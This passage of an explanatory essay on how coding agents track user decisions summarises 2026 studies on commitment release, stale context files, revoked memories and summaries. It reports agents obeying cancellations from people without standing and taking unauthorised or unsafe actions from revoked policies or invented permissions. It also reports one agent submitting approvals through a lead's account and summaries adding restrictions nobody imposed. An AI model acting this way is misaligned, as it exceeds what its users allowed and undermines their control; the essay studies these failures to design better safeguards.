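A switch to a fixed delay looks the same in the code whether the agent cancelled its commitment or the user released the agent from it. Cancelling is sometimes acceptable, depending on the policy, which could always allow it, allow it only under some condition, or forbid it. Singh considers these terms as important as the terms for satisfying the commitment. The user might let the agent change its own 30% jitter freely but require it to ask before dropping backoff.

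The server engineer is neither the creditor nor the context, so the message can't release the agent. It could if the team had a policy that server engineers decide how apps contact their server. If the user had assigned the app to a colleague, the agent would need the colleague's approval instead of hers.

Singh (2019) notes in later lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, that a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it. That works for a company that hires a subcontractor, but an agent's Monday session no longer exists on Friday, so the new session can learn what it has taken on only from a record.

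Such a record needs to show the commitment's current state. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a commitment can be active, pending, satisfied, violated, terminated or expired. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that hand work to each other. Each handover creates a record of the two parties, the outcome, the terms and the current state. The parties can negotiate the outcome and terms only while the state is "requested".

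### Rank in the two published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat people's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should obey a "chain of command" even when "some people might disagree with the result". The chain consists of the Model Spec itself and any relevant instructions from users, developers or OpenAI. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the February 2025 version as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec.

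Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. It puts more emphasis on how to disagree, saying that Claude should "speak frankly" and treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". For the retry function, that suggests the agent should tell the user that the reason for her instruction no longer seems to apply, then leave the choice to her. OpenAI's chain of command leads to much the same behaviour, since an agent's belief that a fixed delay is better doesn't outrank her instruction.

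Rank helps most when the people involved are at different levels, such as an operator who forbids something and a user who asks for it. But the user and the server engineer might both be ordinary users of the same agent, and then rank alone would not determine whether one can lift a rule the other set.

These documents also describe what the companies intend, which may differ from what the models do. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match its ideals.

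### Cancellations from the wrong person

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether agents distinguish between people who can release them from a promise and people who can't. In a simulated office chat, someone asks a shared assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it, and then someone sends a message cancelling the request. Following Singh, the researchers give "standing" to cancel only to the requester, anyone the requester names, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Seniority alone doesn't give a manager standing.

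An agent can mistakenly drop a promise because the wrong person cancelled it, or carry out a promise after the right person cancelled it. Larger models mostly made the first mistake. With no policy in the prompt, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Smaller models often made the second mistake. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the requester cancelled it, typically having replied that it understood.

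Five of the six models also went ahead with a cancelled request in 67 to 100% of runs when a colleague who was only a bystander told them to, after the requester had cancelled it. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise mostly stopped the larger models from dropping promises on a colleague's word, but it didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. Wei and colleagues therefore tried giving the agents more information. The table shows how often each model carried out a promise that someone with standing had cancelled.

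| Model | No extra information | Record of who is owed the promise | Same record, plus any release | Ledger the agent keeps itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 74% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 47% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The second column shows the risk of leaving a record out of date. When the prompt still contained a note that the agent owed Alice a room after she had cancelled, several models became more likely to book it. Adding to the record that Alice had released the agent from this commitment more than reversed the effect in most models.

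The ledger in the last column worked well when the right person cancelled a decision. Without the policy, though, agents also recorded cancellations by people without the authority to cancel, in 42 to 85% of the relevant runs, and then followed those records. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% for the policy alone. The other models gained less, and their gains may be due to chance.

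The chats were scripted and most models ran without reasoning, so the exact rates may not carry over to coding agents. Reasoning helped the smaller models remember a cancellation, but it also made them more likely to accept one from the wrong person.

If the server engineer had written only "Retries are limited now", it wouldn't matter whether the engineer had the authority to change the decision. Anyone can report a fact, and the agent should check it. But the engineer also gave permission for the fixed delay, so the agent can use the reported fact as a reason to ask the user whether to allow that delay.

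### Instruction files that have gone out of date

Suppose the user approves the fixed delay and the agent rewrites the function, but nobody changes the line in the context file that forbids a fixed delay. The next session will start with a context file that contradicts the code.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested agents on 40 small Python projects whose context files no longer matched the code. One project's context file had an instruction to report messages with Python's `print` function, but all the existing code used a logging library. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. Their choices followed the outdated file 90.1% of the time and the existing code 4.2% of the time.

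Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the context file as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool output no authority of its own, and developers train models to give it less weight than instructions so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training can lead a model to give an outdated line in the context file more weight than the code it once described.

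Their fix is one sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all the user's projects. The sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and existing code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, no agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4% of runs.

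The fix works because the file was the outdated source in every project. It would mislead an agent on a team like the one gradually removing a library, where the code lagged behind a correct file. It might also lead an agent to copy a fixed delay that an earlier session had introduced by mistake. The second half of the sentence is safer because reporting a conflict lets the user say which source is right.

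Xu and Wu also distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages". An agent can check a description against the code, but nothing in the code can make a rule false. People often write descriptions as commands, so "Use exponential backoff" could be either unless the file records that the user chose it.

Outdated instructions can last for a while even in busy projects. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, one of its instruction files for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

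### Outdated memories that agents don't check

An agent with a large store of memories can't check every one before it acts. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) examines which ones it chooses to check. In the study, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a business, each linked to its source record, and can look up only two of those records. According to one memory, a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again. A later record has withdrawn that ban, but nobody has updated the memory. Then a competitor cuts its prices, which makes the discount attractive.

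The experiment ran as follows:

1. On day 76 of the scenario, the agent names the two memories it wants to check and a provisional action.
2. The archive returns the original records. If a newer record has replaced one of them, the archive includes it as well.
3. On day 79, the agent decides what to do.

The six models, from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, checked the source of the ban in about a fifth of runs, so they followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 runs (77.3%). When Nakayashiki removed the ban from that memory and left the rest, the models checked the source in about two-thirds of runs. They seem to scrutinize a memory less when it reads like a settled rule.

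Nakayashiki then kept the limit at two but replaced one of the agent's choices with the record that mattered. Decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents therefore usually followed a correction once they saw it. When they had chosen to check the ban themselves, they followed the newer record in all 32 cases.

No real harness could make this substitution, because it requires knowing in advance which memory is outdated. Nakayashiki also tried a general instruction telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on something they are considering. In a similar store with three such limits, this raised correct decisions by 89 points. Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory did not clearly change what the agents checked. The instruction may work less well in a store with hundreds of limits. The scenario was also built so that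 the outdated limit blocked the most tempting action.

Two checks for six memories is also a tight limit. When the agents were allowed four, they checked the ban's source in 88.7% of runs. A coding agent can usually spare the effort to open one linked record before it follows a rule that blocks its preferred change, and these results suggest that such a rule is a good one to check.

### Revoked memories that still come back

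Marking an old memory as revoked doesn't help if the harness doesn't use the mark. Many memory systems keep revoked facts so that people can see what was true at a given time. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five of these systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed one reviewer to approve a software release, and the new one prohibited that. An agent then asked the memory system an ordinary question and chose an action.

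Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with a protective filter switched off each returned both the revoked policy and the current one, and ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario. Across nine models, the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

The rate was much lower in scenarios where the system prompt also prohibited the action. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials without such a rule and 12.9% of trials with one, or 4.6% if one unusual scenario about deleting backups is left out. The two groups used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule. A model might refuse some of the prohibited actions, such as deleting audit logs, even without a rule.

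Telling the agents to disregard superseded facts reduced the overall rate of unsafe actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%. The agents received the text of both policies but not the mark showing which one had been revoked, so they had to guess. When the software removed revoked records before the agent saw them, the unsafe actions stopped.

That filter works only if revoked policies are marked accurately. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, three of the systems never recorded that the old policy had been revoked, and the other two recorded it in only some scenarios. An early version of the researchers' filter guessed a policy's age from its position in the search results. In one test, it removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both records and reports a conflict when it can't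 tell which is newer.

### Summaries that invent permissions

Compaction can lose the withdrawal of a permission as easily as it loses a rule. If the user said on Monday that the agent could deploy the app and changed her mind on Tuesday, a summary that keeps only Monday's message makes it look as if the agent may still deploy it.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for such errors in the summaries that small open models write for themselves. Chu compared each summary with a list of what the agent was allowed to do in that simulated task. In one set of new tasks, false permissions appeared in 0.1% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those from gpt-oss-20b. These rates are probably underestimates, because the AI models that confirmed the errors read only the summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

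In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary mentioned the approval and a condition, but not the withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. It never renamed it when Chu replaced the summary's false sentence with neutral filler.

Of the 42 false permissions in the main follow-up tests and a later set, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything. The second kind resembles what Wei and colleagues found in their chats, except that here the summary turned the remark into an apparent permission.

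In two sets of reruns, agents started from 30 summaries that contained a false permission and took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. That fell to 7 when the false sentences were replaced, but was almost unchanged, at 25, when other sentences were replaced instead. Agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. This is fairly good evidence that the false sentences caused many of the actions, but Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and all of the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, replacing the false sentences reduced unauthorised actions only from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

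Some summaries also included restrictions that nobody had imposed, usually a need for approval. The system prompt had said, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced this with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request could make approval necessary, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for required approvals about as often as before. A context file should therefore say which decisions need the user's approval, since a vague warning may lead a later session to treat its own guesses as the user's rules.

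### Requirements that change during a job

A user can also change her mind within one conversation, leaving both the old and new decisions in the agent's context. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a user arrives at the final requirements affects the code. They gave agents the same five tasks in several versions. The direct version stated the final requirements once. Others repeated them, split them across messages, replaced an earlier requirement, or cancelled a temporary one. The agents started coding only after they had seen every message.

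In one task, a function looked up passwords and other secrets. It had to raise an error if a required secret was missing, but could return a default if an optional one was. In one version of the conversation, the user first asked for the old behaviour and then replaced it with these rules. An agent that had succeeded when given the rules directly failed this version because it kept the old behaviour for required secrets.

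The route made almost no difference to the average success rate, which was 78.8% with the direct version and 78.7% with the others. But of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version and completed all the others, the agent failed at least one of the others in 35.

Plain repetition led to 19 failures, compared with 8 for replaced requirements and 13 for cancelled ones, so the results don't show that agents struggle with changed requirements in particular. Agents also vary from run to run, so some of the 35 might have failed if they had tried the direct version again. Wu and colleagues accept that their controls can't identify the cause.

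*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests longer jobs, in which the agent writes code after each request. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks that grow over two to eight stages. In an example based on the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. At every stage, tests check the new requirement and all the earlier ones.

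In FeatureLoop, twelve models completed an average of 40.3% of tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. Another study found that agents build a less faithful system when a design arrives over about 60 requests. These results do not necessarily conflict, because FeatureLoop's stages give the agent extra chances to work on the code, and FeatureLoop measures whether the code passes tests, while the other study measures whether the system matches a research design.

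Even when agents received failure reports, only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two rounds of correction. Of the requirements that had worked and were tested again, 11.4% later failed. Some of these failures may be accidents rather than forgotten decisions, since a new feature can break an old one.

FeatureLoop never withdraws a requirement, so an agent that refused to drop any would lose no points for it. SpecPath does withdraw requirements, but only before the agent has written any code. Neither benchmark tests the user's situation on Friday, when she withdraws a decision that a working function, a context file and an automated test already reflect.

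### Keeping decisions that can still be changed

Many of the methods that stop an agent from losing a decision also make an outdated one harder to remove. Constraint Pinning puts a rule back into the prompt after every compaction. If the user lifts her rule on Thursday about the login code but the harness doesn't remove it from the separate store, the agent will keep receiving it. Labelling the rule as one that no message can override protects it from impostors, but might also lead the agent to reject the user's own change. The automated test for Monday's decision can likewise keep enforcing that decision after the user has changed it.

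A harness therefore needs to store more than the text of the decision. Four further pieces of information would address most of the failures in these experiments:

- **Status** shows whether the decision is active, suspended, superseded or withdrawn. The agent has to see it, or the harness has to use it to filter what the agent sees. Otherwise the record can become the kind of note that led Gemma to book a room after Alice had cancelled.
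- **Author** shows who made the decision and who may change it. This entry has to be reliable. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology company in which 71 of 263 code changes rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.
- **Scope** shows where the decision applies. In another study they cite, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never acted outside the request when the prompt listed what was authorised and what was out of scope. Without that list, it did so in 17.1% of runs.
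- **A link to the replacement** takes a reader from the old decision to the new one. Nakayashiki's agents nearly always followed a correction when it appeared beneath the record they had opened.

Wu and colleagues propose a similar ledger for coding agents but haven't tested it. The closest test is the chat experiment, where the ledger worked well only with a rule about who could change it.

If the user agrees on Friday to return to a fixed delay, the old record might look like this:

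- **Decision 7:** Retry failed fetches with exponential backoff and jitter, never a fixed delay.
- **Reason:** After an outage, every phone would retry at once.
- **Decided by:** The user, on Monday. The agent chose the 30% jitter.
- **May be changed by:** The user. The agent may adjust the jitter.
- **Scope:** Background fetches in the app, but not test scripts.
- **Status:** Superseded on Friday, with the user's approval.
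- **Replaced by:** Decision 12, which allows a fixed delay while the server limits retries.

The agent also has to update every copy of Monday's rule. The rule is in the context file, the automated test and perhaps a saved memory, and a later session may read any of these without opening the record. If only the test is out of date, it will fail, and the next agent may ask the user a question she has already answered. An outdated line in the context file could do more harm, because an agent might restore backoff to the code without asking her. If each copy included the number of the decision it came from, the agent could find them all with one search for "Decision 7".
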